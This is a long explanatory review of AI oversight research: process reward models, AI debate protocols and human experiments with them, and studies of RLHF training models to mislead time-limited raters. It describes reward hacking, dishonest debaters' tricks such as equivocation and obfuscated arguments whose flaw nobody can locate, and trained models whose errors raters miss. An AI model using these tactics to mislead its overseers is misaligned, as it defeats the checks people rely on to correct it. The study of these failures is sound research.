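| Small model trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
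| Small model trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

In the last two columns, the grader only judges whether a whole response is correct, so guessing would score 50. The human labels from 2023 still work well on *ProcessBench*, where a small model trained on them scores within two points of Claude Fable 5.1. They help much less on olympiad proofs. The model trained on PRM800K accepted about 79% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench, although human graders had found only 30% fully correct. When asked to choose one of 16 proofs, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. Training on LeanPRM raised this only to 35.9%.

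A small reward model may still be useful in training, where a developer has to score huge numbers of solutions with little compute. The risk is reward hacking, in which the AI system learns to write steps that score well without reasoning any better. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a reward model trained on ground-truth first-error labels was prone to rapid reward hacking. Their own model was less prone to it but didn't eliminate the problem. The two models had different labels but used the same idea of a first error, so we can't tell from the experiment whether labels on later steps would help.

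Gadetsky and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues all still define their targets by the first mistake, even though Lightman and colleagues' argument about the cost of human labour no longer applies to them. With Lean in particular, checking past the first mistake would take little extra work, because it accepts placeholders for unproved claims. A developer could put a placeholder in place of the failed step, and Lean would continue as if the claim were true. This would show whether each later step follows from the earlier ones, though not whether the later steps are true, and a second failure would often be an independent mistake. The method works only for arguments that an AI system can write in Lean, so a person would still have to check, for example, the evaporation figure in a report on a town's reservoir.

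## Debates decided by a single disputed claim

The readers, referees and labellers described so far had to find errors themselves. In AI debate, a second AI system looks for errors, and a person judges only the point the two systems disagree on. Someone who could never read a thousand-page proof might still be able to tell whether one line follows from the one before.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a system answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information, and one copy's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, training should push both copies towards honesty.

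### Why one flaw can settle the debate

Suppose one system, Alice, gives the eight-step reservoir answer but leaves out the paper mill. The other, Bob, objects that the mill also draws on the reservoir. If Alice denies this, she loses the debate if she is wrong about the mill, so the judge only has to check that claim and can ignore the evaporation, the pumps and the arithmetic.

Irving and colleagues say that exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, even if the opponent gave several, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for leaving any argument unanswered. Letting one flaw decide the debate keeps it short. The full case for Alice's answer branches into claims, arguments for those claims, and further arguments for those arguments, but a debate follows only one branch. Bob wants to win, so he picks the branch where Alice is weakest. If she can defend that one,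 she could presumably have defended the others.

Counting primes is a cleaner example. Alice says how many primes are below some huge number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Each round halves the range, so a dispute over a million numbers takes about 20 rounds.

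Debaters also must not be able to switch to another claim when their first is challenged. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2. Alice can't then attack Theorem 14.2, because by calling the lemma the first mistake she accepted everything before it. Marking the first mistake saved labour in PRM800K, and here it also stops the dispute from spreading to earlier parts of the proof.

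Deciding a debate by a single disputed claim suits conjunctive arguments, in which every step must hold, but refuting one support of a cumulative argument shouldn't defeat the whole argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They aren't sure people can judge such debates well. They also expect some judges to resist the rule that one flaw loses the debate, and to keep believing a debater's more moving argument after the opponent has shown that another of that debater's arguments was misleading.

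"AI Safety via Debate" proves that, with perfect play, a judge with limited computing power can get the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE. This includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A judge who only checks a single written solution is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and experiments with people soon showed why this assumption matters.

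### Testing the rules with people

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people played the debaters. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky puzzles. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

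Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. They repeated the most compelling part of their case and steered the discussion away from the weak parts. The researchers therefore introduced a fixed structure:

1. Each debater supports their position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters.
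2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. The debater facing an objection either concedes it, which adds it to their own argument, or challenges it.
4. The debate moves to one challenged objection, and a new round begins about whether that objection is good.
5. When no challenged objections are left, or the debate reaches its limit on rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

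Unlike first-error rejection, these rules let a debater concede a repairable flaw. If Bob points out a typo in the reservoir answer, Alice can accept the correction and carry on. She should challenge an objection only if she expects to win the dispute, because losing it means losing the debate.

In the researchers' illustration, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are actually eight. To support this, the debater says that five of them are no greater than 10, and the honest debater objects that only four are. In the next round, the dishonest debater says that there are two primes "between 5 and 10", and the honest debater objects that there is only one. The judge now has to check only a few numbers.

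But "between 5 and 10" could include 5. If it does, the claim about two primes is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the claim is false. A dishonest debater can switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument is under attack. The same thing happened in the physics debates. One debater argued that as air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over the side of the tub. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending the increase, and the ice plus the air when defending the spill.

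The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. Human debaters can't be copied, so they either went back and replayed the debate when an answer surprised their opponent, or relied on a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. If the answers conflict, the honest debater can show them to the judge, who assumes that one side never lies and is told to decide against anyone caught lying. This is the *falsus in uno* rule again, but it is better justified here than in court because the experimenters know that one debater is honest.

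Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe more loopholes and fixes from 2020:

- Dishonest debaters made claims that were all true but misleading together. The new rules let the opponent dispute whether the claims support the answer.
- A debater could return to the same question again and again to avoid losing. Choosing where the debate goes next now costs a small part of the score.
- Judges rewarded overconfidence. If a claim is 98% likely to be true, a debater who says 99.99% looks better than one who says 98% in 98% of cases. A scoring rule now penalises heavily the remaining 2%.

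### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

None of these fixes dealt with obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long false argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Its makers multiplied two large primes and kept them secret. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors other than itself, and it goes like this:

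1. The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows that the number has factors without finding them, and gives a proof that the test is reliable.
2. The dishonest debater says there are no factors. They split the candidates into two ranges and claim that neither range contains one. (It is enough to search up to the square root, because any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than that.)
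3. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Always knowing would amount to being able to find the factors.
4. The honest debater has to guess. After a wrong guess, the debate is about a true claim, and the dishonest debater will win it. After a right guess, the dishonest debater splits the range again.

If each guess has a 50% chance of being right, the honest debater has about a one-in-a-million chance of still being on a false claim after 20 splits. They can still truthfully say there must be a mistake somewhere. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the primality test works, so a judge who understands neither argument can't tell from this complaint which debater is right.

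Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that a mistake in the short proof would be much easier to find than a factor. The general method is harder to counter. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, *F*. They pick some claim *A* that is about 50% likely to be true and that neither debater can settle, and argue:

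- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

If *A* is false, the first line is wrong. If *A* is true, the second line is wrong, because *F* is false. So exactly one line is wrong, and nobody knows which. The debater can defend each line by splitting it in two the same way, using a new uncertain claim each time. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one of them is false.

Barnes and Christiano report that they could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they studied. The honest arguments were also long and depended on most of their steps, so they didn't look obviously different. Two partly written-out honest arguments had about 30 and more than 20 claims. In the final claims of those argument trees, the debaters disagreed most over whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely. A judge can hardly tell these apart, yet an argument with 30 independent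 steps, each 96% likely to be true, has only a 29% chance of being sound throughout.

The judge therefore needs a rule for cases where one side suspects a flaw but can't point to it. Under the 2019 rules, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show what was wrong with it, so a large enough false argument would win. If suspicion alone were enough to reject an argument, long honest arguments would lose, because anyone can say that a long argument probably contains a mistake. The judge could settle these cases if they knew whether the debaters would have found any flaw. Often an expert's only grounds for judging this are years of experience with similar problems, which are hard to convey in a debate.

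### What random checks can find

When debaters can't locate a flaw, a judge can still check steps at random. Barnes and Christiano conclude that this works for two kinds of argument: those short enough for a search to find a single flaw, and those robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. For an argument with 1,000 steps and a checker who recognises every flaw, the chances are:

| Flawed steps | Chance that 20 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
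|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 950 |
| 10 | 18% | about 260 |
| 100 | 88% | 29 |

To find a lone flaw, the checker has to read nearly every step. When 10% of the steps are flawed, the number of checks needed to find one hardly depends on the argument's length, and 29 would be enough even for a million steps.

These chances determine how strongly a clean result suggests that an argument is sound. Suppose half of all arguments are sound and the other half have one flaw each. An argument that passes 20 checks then still has a 49.5% chance of being flawed. If the flawed arguments have 100 flaws each, the chance falls to about 11%.

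Checking only a random sample of steps also limits false alarms, which add up with every step read. With 20 random checks, a reader who catches 70% of flaws and wrongly flags 1% of sound steps would reject about 18% of sound arguments and 81% of arguments with 100 flaws.

Ideally, every false argument would be wrong in many places. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that a formal proof can always be rewritten to have this property. The rewritten version, called a probabilistically checkable proof, is longer than the original, but a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen symbols of it. A correct proof of a true statement always passes the check. If the statement is false, any purported proof of it fails at least half the time, so ten independent checks would miss the error less than one time in a thousand.

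The rewriting spreads every error across the text, so an author can't confine one to a single obscure step. But it requires a complete proof in a formal language. An expert who trusts an answer partly from experience doesn't have one, and neither does a town with a question about its reservoir.

### Prover-estimator debate

Another approach does not require the honest side to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol, first published in 2025, that gives the two AI systems different jobs. The prover answers the question and breaks the answer into subclaims. The estimator estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. The prover then picks one subclaim and claims that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

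The prover receives a reward proportional to the estimator's error if it correctly names the error's direction, and a penalty if it names the wrong direction. The protocol measures the error against a human judgement in the last round. In earlier rounds, it compares the estimator's previous probabilities with its latest ones.

Suppose a false answer rests on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system knows which. Under the older rules, the honest side would have to guess, and would usually lose. Under the newer rules, the estimator can give each subclaim a 90% probability and still say that the answer is wrong, because one of the subclaims is certainly false. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The prover can expect to gain only if it knows something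 about the subclaims that the estimator doesn't.

However, an estimator can also cast doubt on an honest argument by slightly lowering many probabilities. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable. Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are distributed. When ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims create only a small doubt about the conclusion.

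In one of their examples, the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. The majority is lost if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 1/0.25, or 4, however many studies there are. In a conjunctive argument with 50 steps, a single wrong step is enough to change the conclusion. If that step is chosen at random, each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1/0.02, or 50, and it rises with every step added.

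The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable, an honest prover is sure of a minimum average payoff, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff close to what its share of correct answers deserves. This estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, provided that each claim splits into only a few subclaims. It works even if the prover's argument is unstable or obfuscated.

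Soundness holds on average over many questions, so a false argument can still win a particular debate. The theorem also only shows that a good estimator exists. The construction in the proof uses the right answers, which nobody has in practice, so a developer would have to hope that training finds a similar estimator. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in the first version's definition of stability.

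Stability also affects how many debates training requires. If each claim splits into ten subclaims over three levels, there are 1,000 claims at the bottom. A developer would need on the order of ρ³ debates to get a useful training signal, which is 64 if ρ is 4. If every claim depends on all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10 and the number of debates is 1,000, which is no better than checking the bottom claims at random.

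So the protocol rejects some honest arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe choice, because the protocol can't tell true from false when an argument is unstable. A critic can reply that telling true from false was the original problem, and that a judge could always be safe by rejecting every long argument that might be obfuscated. The protocol's usefulness depends on how often an honest prover can find a stable argument. In the reservoir example, the prover might add records of water levels from earlier dry summers, which support the conclusion without relying on the eight steps. A mathematical proof usually has no such independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having Lean check the mathematical subclaims and leaving the rest to debate.

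### Judges who see one step each

Ought, a research organisation, tested a strict version of the one-flaw rule in 2020. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about each that was either very likely true or very likely false. They supported each claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert chose quotations to rebut each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step and rated how likely it was to hold. If the judges' combined rating for any step was too low, the whole claim failed.

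The 49 claims that Ought analysed had about four steps each, with seven or eight ratings per step. The rule rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. It used nearly the lowest rating for each step, so one low rating out of about 30 could get a claim rejected. Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, so they would probably do worse on new reviews. With a more forgiving way of combining the ratings, the rule rejected 12 true claims and accepted 9 false ones.

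Ought examined those 21 mistakes. Errors by the experts who wrote the claims, subclaims and quotations contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 false rejections. Many of these errors were probably repairable, such as an overly specific subclaim. A debater could have conceded them under the rules that Barnes and colleagues tested.

In 8 of the 9 false acceptances, judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but not that he or she was glad because of its politics. The reviewer admired it as art. The rebutting expert could reply only with quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing. The forgotten paper mill is the same sort of flaw, and a rule that depends on identifying a bad step works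 poorly for such omissions.

### Judges who choose when to stop

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had judges follow whole debates about science fiction stories the judges hadn't read. In each debate, two debaters argued for different answers to a question about the story and could quote short passages, which the software verified. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who defends the wrong answer half the time.

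Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate had no advantage, with 78% accuracy against 80% for consultancy. Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4 repeated itself, used fewer quotations, and was bad at arguing for wrong answers.

The judges decided when to end each debate, so this is one of the few studies that recorded when people stopped. After each round, they gave a probability for each answer and either finished or paid a small penalty to continue. If *p* is the probability that a judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they continued, their score was

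log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

A judge who stops at once with a 50% guess scores −1. On average, a round of debate told the judges 0.09 bits about the answer and cost them 0.05, so it was usually worth having. (The early rounds may have provided most of that information.)

Judges reached the wrong verdict in about 24 debates. In a quarter of these (roughly six), the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. In another 8% (roughly two), the judge stopped immediately after changing their mind. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations. That seems sensible, but they don't report how often judges who stopped after one round were right, so the figures don't show that stopping early caused the mistakes.

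There is better evidence that the judges were overconfident. Judges who ended a debate at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time, so they were wrong more than twice as often as their confidence implied.

Although the researchers didn't tell the judges to punish lies, judges usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious one. This sometimes led them to the wrong verdict. In 8% of the wrong verdicts, the debater with the right answer had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. In 46%, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence from the story.

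### Judges with beliefs of their own

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied people with prior beliefs about the topic under debate, which few people have about an unfamiliar science fiction story. Their five experiments had 507 participants and covered ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. In the basic version, participants chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

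Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate (*p* = 0.028), but didn't clearly change in the consultancy version, where it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is reasonable evidence that reading a debate improved people's answers, but the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people, which puts the final accuracy somewhere between 47% and 68%. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show that people did better than guessing after the debate.

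Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, because the final figure is close to the 57.6% in the basic version. But their test against chance gave *p* = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons, so the rise isn't evidence of an effect. The difference between the two versions could also be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

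People's confidence was again a useful but imperfect guide to whether they were right. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61% of the answers people gave after reading a debate were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave the highest accuracy in the study, at 65%.

These experiments don't test obfuscated arguments, because the debates were short and the questions needed specialist knowledge more than long chains of reasoning. Michael's and Carro's judges also read the whole debate without narrowing it to one claim. Barnes and Christiano found the problem by having experts try hard to win with false arguments over many rounds, and no large experiment of that kind seems to exist.

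### When the judge is a weaker AI system

Developers would probably train an AI judge to decide most debates. Carro and colleagues had mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) offers an explanation. A stronger AI system solved programming and logic problems, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was right. In the debate version, a critic also read the solution and said whether it agreed. Unlike a debater assigned to the opposing side, the critic didn't have to object.

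Compared with hearing only from the system that wrote the solution, debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of systems and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the gain was 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that weighs right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions, while rejecting right ones at roughly the same rate.

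In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges did less checking of their own when they had a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

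Further rounds of argument brought no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. So for these problems, a single criticism did about as well as a full debate, with less work. However, the judges could see the whole problem and solution, so they could check an objection themselves. Rebuttals might matter more to a judge who can't, because the author's reply may be the only sign that the critic has made a mistake.

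## Raters with a few minutes, and models trained on their approval

In a debate, an AI critic tells the judge where to look, but most people who rate AI answers have only the answer, a few minutes, and sometimes a source to compare it with. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to a model's mistakes when developers train it to win such raters' approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.

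The experiment used two 7-billion-parameter models that were far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, and critics have found serious problems with how the researchers trained them. But it is still one of the few studies in which people checked a model's work before and after such training.

### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Raters could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. At an ordinary reading speed, they could read only about a fifth of the passage in that time, so they had to search for the relevant part.

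The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test inputs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem.

The raters were 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python and 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts and dropped people who did badly in a trial round.

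For the questions, the researchers trained one reward model on human verdicts about similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for those. In a pilot study, raters had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

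| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The paper's abstract reports that wrong approvals rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, but the first and last rows show that these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved about 60% more of the wrong outputs than before. Harder questions can't explain the increase, because the researchers compared only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed.

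In the first row, raters did worse than a coin after training. Missed errors alone wouldn't produce a figure of 58.5% unless about nine in ten answers were wrong. If about half were right, raters must also have failed to approve roughly half of the right ones. (The researchers counted "unsure" as not approving.)

The raters don't seem to have been slacking. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

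### What the raters had stopped finding

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some defended one answer at the start and the other at the end, and some cited irrelevant or nonsensical evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their fallacies were subtler, and raters found the invented or selectively quoted evidence more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that raters usually looked for first.

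In one pair of incorrect programs, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout made the error easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, yet it passed every test the rater wrote.

Rejecting at the first error can't by itself explain a rise in wrong approvals, because it never leads to an approval. The experiment is about the other half of the habit, accepting whatever shows no flaw in the time available. Rejecting a program at the first failed test is sound as long as the test is right, because one wrong result proves the program faulty. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training some passed all three to five tests. Rejecting at the first failure was still sound, but a pass had become much weaker evidence that the program worked.

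Wen and colleagues didn't record where in an argument raters stopped reading, or whether raters who approved a faulty argument had read the faulty passage. They also gave everyone the same time for each task, so we can't tell how many of the missed errors raters would have caught with more time.

### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the question task. They found that the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained saw only the start of the passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, that wasn't enough to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. In those cases, the model could earn more reward only by arguing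 more convincingly for a guess.

Chandna and colleagues got much the same result in simulation with the original setup. Reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

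According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers consider the flawed reward an intended part of the design, because real raters also work with limited information. A reward model that never sees the passage is indeed a fair stand-in for a rater who reads the argument without opening the source. But the 2024 paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention the missing text, and a developer who noticed the omission would normally fix it.

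The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces answers like these, but not the measurements of the raters, who could see the whole passage and approved about two thirds of the wrong answers. A model can become more accurate while the mistakes it still makes become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the experiment, so it is unknown whether their corrected model's remaining mistakes were easier to spot.

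The programming result is somewhat more reliable, because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward resembled what raters did. But the software cut off about 35% of the descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody seems to have rerun the task with these faults corrected and new human raters.

### How approval selects for errors that raters miss

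The general mechanism doesn't depend on this experiment. Suppose a model's wrong answers contain two kinds of error in equal numbers. Raters catch 80% of the first kind and 30% of the second, or 55% overall. The developer discards the answers that raters reject and trains the model to write more answers like the rest.

Of 1,000 wrong answers, 450 pass, 100 with errors that are easy to catch and 350 with errors that are hard to catch. If the model's next wrong answers have the same mix as those that passed, raters will catch 41% of them. After a second round of selection, they will catch 34%. The raters are as careful as ever, but the errors they catch well disappear first. This involves no intent to deceive, and the model needs no information about how raters work.

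More generally, let μ be the average chance of catching an error and σ² the variance of that chance from one error to another. An error with chance *c* of being caught survives with probability 1 − *c*, so the average catch rate among the survivors is

E[*c*(1 − *c*)] / E[1 − *c*] = μ − σ²/(1 − μ)

In the example, σ² is 0.0625 and the drop is 0.0625/0.45, or about 14 percentage points. If every error were equally easy to catch, σ² would be zero and selection would not change the catch rate.

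Selection also removes wrong answers, which is the point of it. Suppose half of the answers are right at the start and raters approve 90% of the right ones:

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Chance of catching a wrong answer | 55% | 41% | 34% |
| All answers: wrong and caught | 27.5% | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| All answers: wrong and missed | 22.5% | 19.6% | 16.3% |

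The model now makes half as many errors, but the errors that raters catch have fallen by 70% and the ones they miss by only about a quarter. A developer who judged progress by the raters' records would think the model had improved much more than it had.

A second rater of the same kind doesn't remove the effect. One round with two independent raters who must both pass an answer leaves the same mix of errors as two rounds with a single rater. Fewer wrong answers get through, but those that do are harder for the next rater to catch. To measure the remaining errors, the developer needs a different kind of check, such as an expert without a time limit, and has to keep the results out of training.

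When raters stop at the first apparent flaw, training can also penalize sound answers. In the reservoir example, the correct figure of 150 litres looks wrong to someone who remembers 210. If raters reject such answers, the model learns to avoid correct figures that surprise people. If raters also read the end of a text less closely than the beginning, as some code reviewers seem to do, errors near the end are more likely to survive.

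Real training is messier than this filter, because a reward model imitates the raters imperfectly. Training can also push a model towards answers unlike any the raters have seen, although the penalty for drifting from the original model limits this. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to references. Someone has to check the references to tell an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and checking is "the expensive step that preference pipelines skip".

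One remedy is to reward correctness itself where a developer can measure it. Wen and colleagues tried this as a comparison, and the resulting models misled raters far less often. But on the questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often marked themselves unsure. Rewarding right answers doesn't teach a model to explain them so that people can check them. *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation instead, in which raters judge an answer after seeing a simulation of its consequences. In the reservoir example, they might see the pumps fail in July, but only if the simulation included the paper mill.

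### Confident wording

A confident tone can make an error harder to catch. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers marked which kinds of error each answer contained, and the researchers checked a subset of 300.

The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, whatever the tone. The gap was about 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 for answers written without instructions about tone and 22 for authoritative ones. The crowdworkers found more factual errors in the cautious answers than in those written without tone instructions, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

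The researchers measured accuracy against their own labels, which they concede weren't strictly unbiased. The figures also leave out answers in which the model refused to help, which were much more common with the cautious instruction. Still, a cautious writer who says "probably" may draw an objection that a confident writer avoids, and a rater who stops at the first apparent flaw would then reject the more careful answer.

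Separate ratings of overall quality rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assured. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

They also found that one obvious fault can affect everything else a rater reports. As an attention check, they showed some crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written to a different request. People marked it down for being off topic, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although putting an answer under the wrong question changes neither. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it guide their other judgements. If so, asking raters to fill in every box on an error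 form won't necessarily recover what they would have found by reading on, because some of the extra errors they report may only reflect their reaction to the first.

### Longer answers

Longer answers take more time to check but give the reader more to check against. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a critical-thinking test. Each answer gave a short analysis and then a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion to the wrong one and left the analysis intact.

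| Length of answer | Wrong answers correctly rejected (95% interval) | Right answers correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% |

These estimates come from a statistical model. They fit the researchers' prediction that medium-length answers would be easiest to judge, but the evidence is weak. The intervals overlap, and the seven wrong answers average little more than two per length group, so one unusually easy question could produce the whole pattern. The researchers also sorted existing answers by length instead of writing short and long versions of the same answer.

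The long answers were also fairly short, at most 150 words, which is less than twice the length of the reservoir answer. All the planted errors were in the conclusion, so the experiment can't show whether people miss errors in the middle of an argument. Some participants noticed the contradiction, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Friedman and colleagues didn't log reading time, so it is unclear whether those who missed it had skimmed the analysis or read it and trusted the conclusion anyway.

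### Where raters stop reading

At least three studies have recorded how people read AI answers while judging them, but none connects how they read to errors in the answers. No published study seems to show where a rater of AI text first noticed a flaw and how much they read afterwards.

The mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues, in which raters skipped more words towards the end of a response, comes closest. It also found that raters reread at least one part of the material in 54% of trials, and returned to the response they chose more often (38%) than to the one they rejected (25%). Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something. So raters who end their first pass early may still go back and read more, although they seem to do so more to confirm their choice than to reconsider the response they rejected.

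Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams and mouse movements to follow 59 online workers as they questioned AI systems and rated the answers. On average, people gave the most attention to the early part of an answer, and they spent a larger share of their time there when the answer was longer. Individuals differed a great deal. Some read steadily to the end, some read to a certain point and then reread what they had seen, and some barely read the answer.

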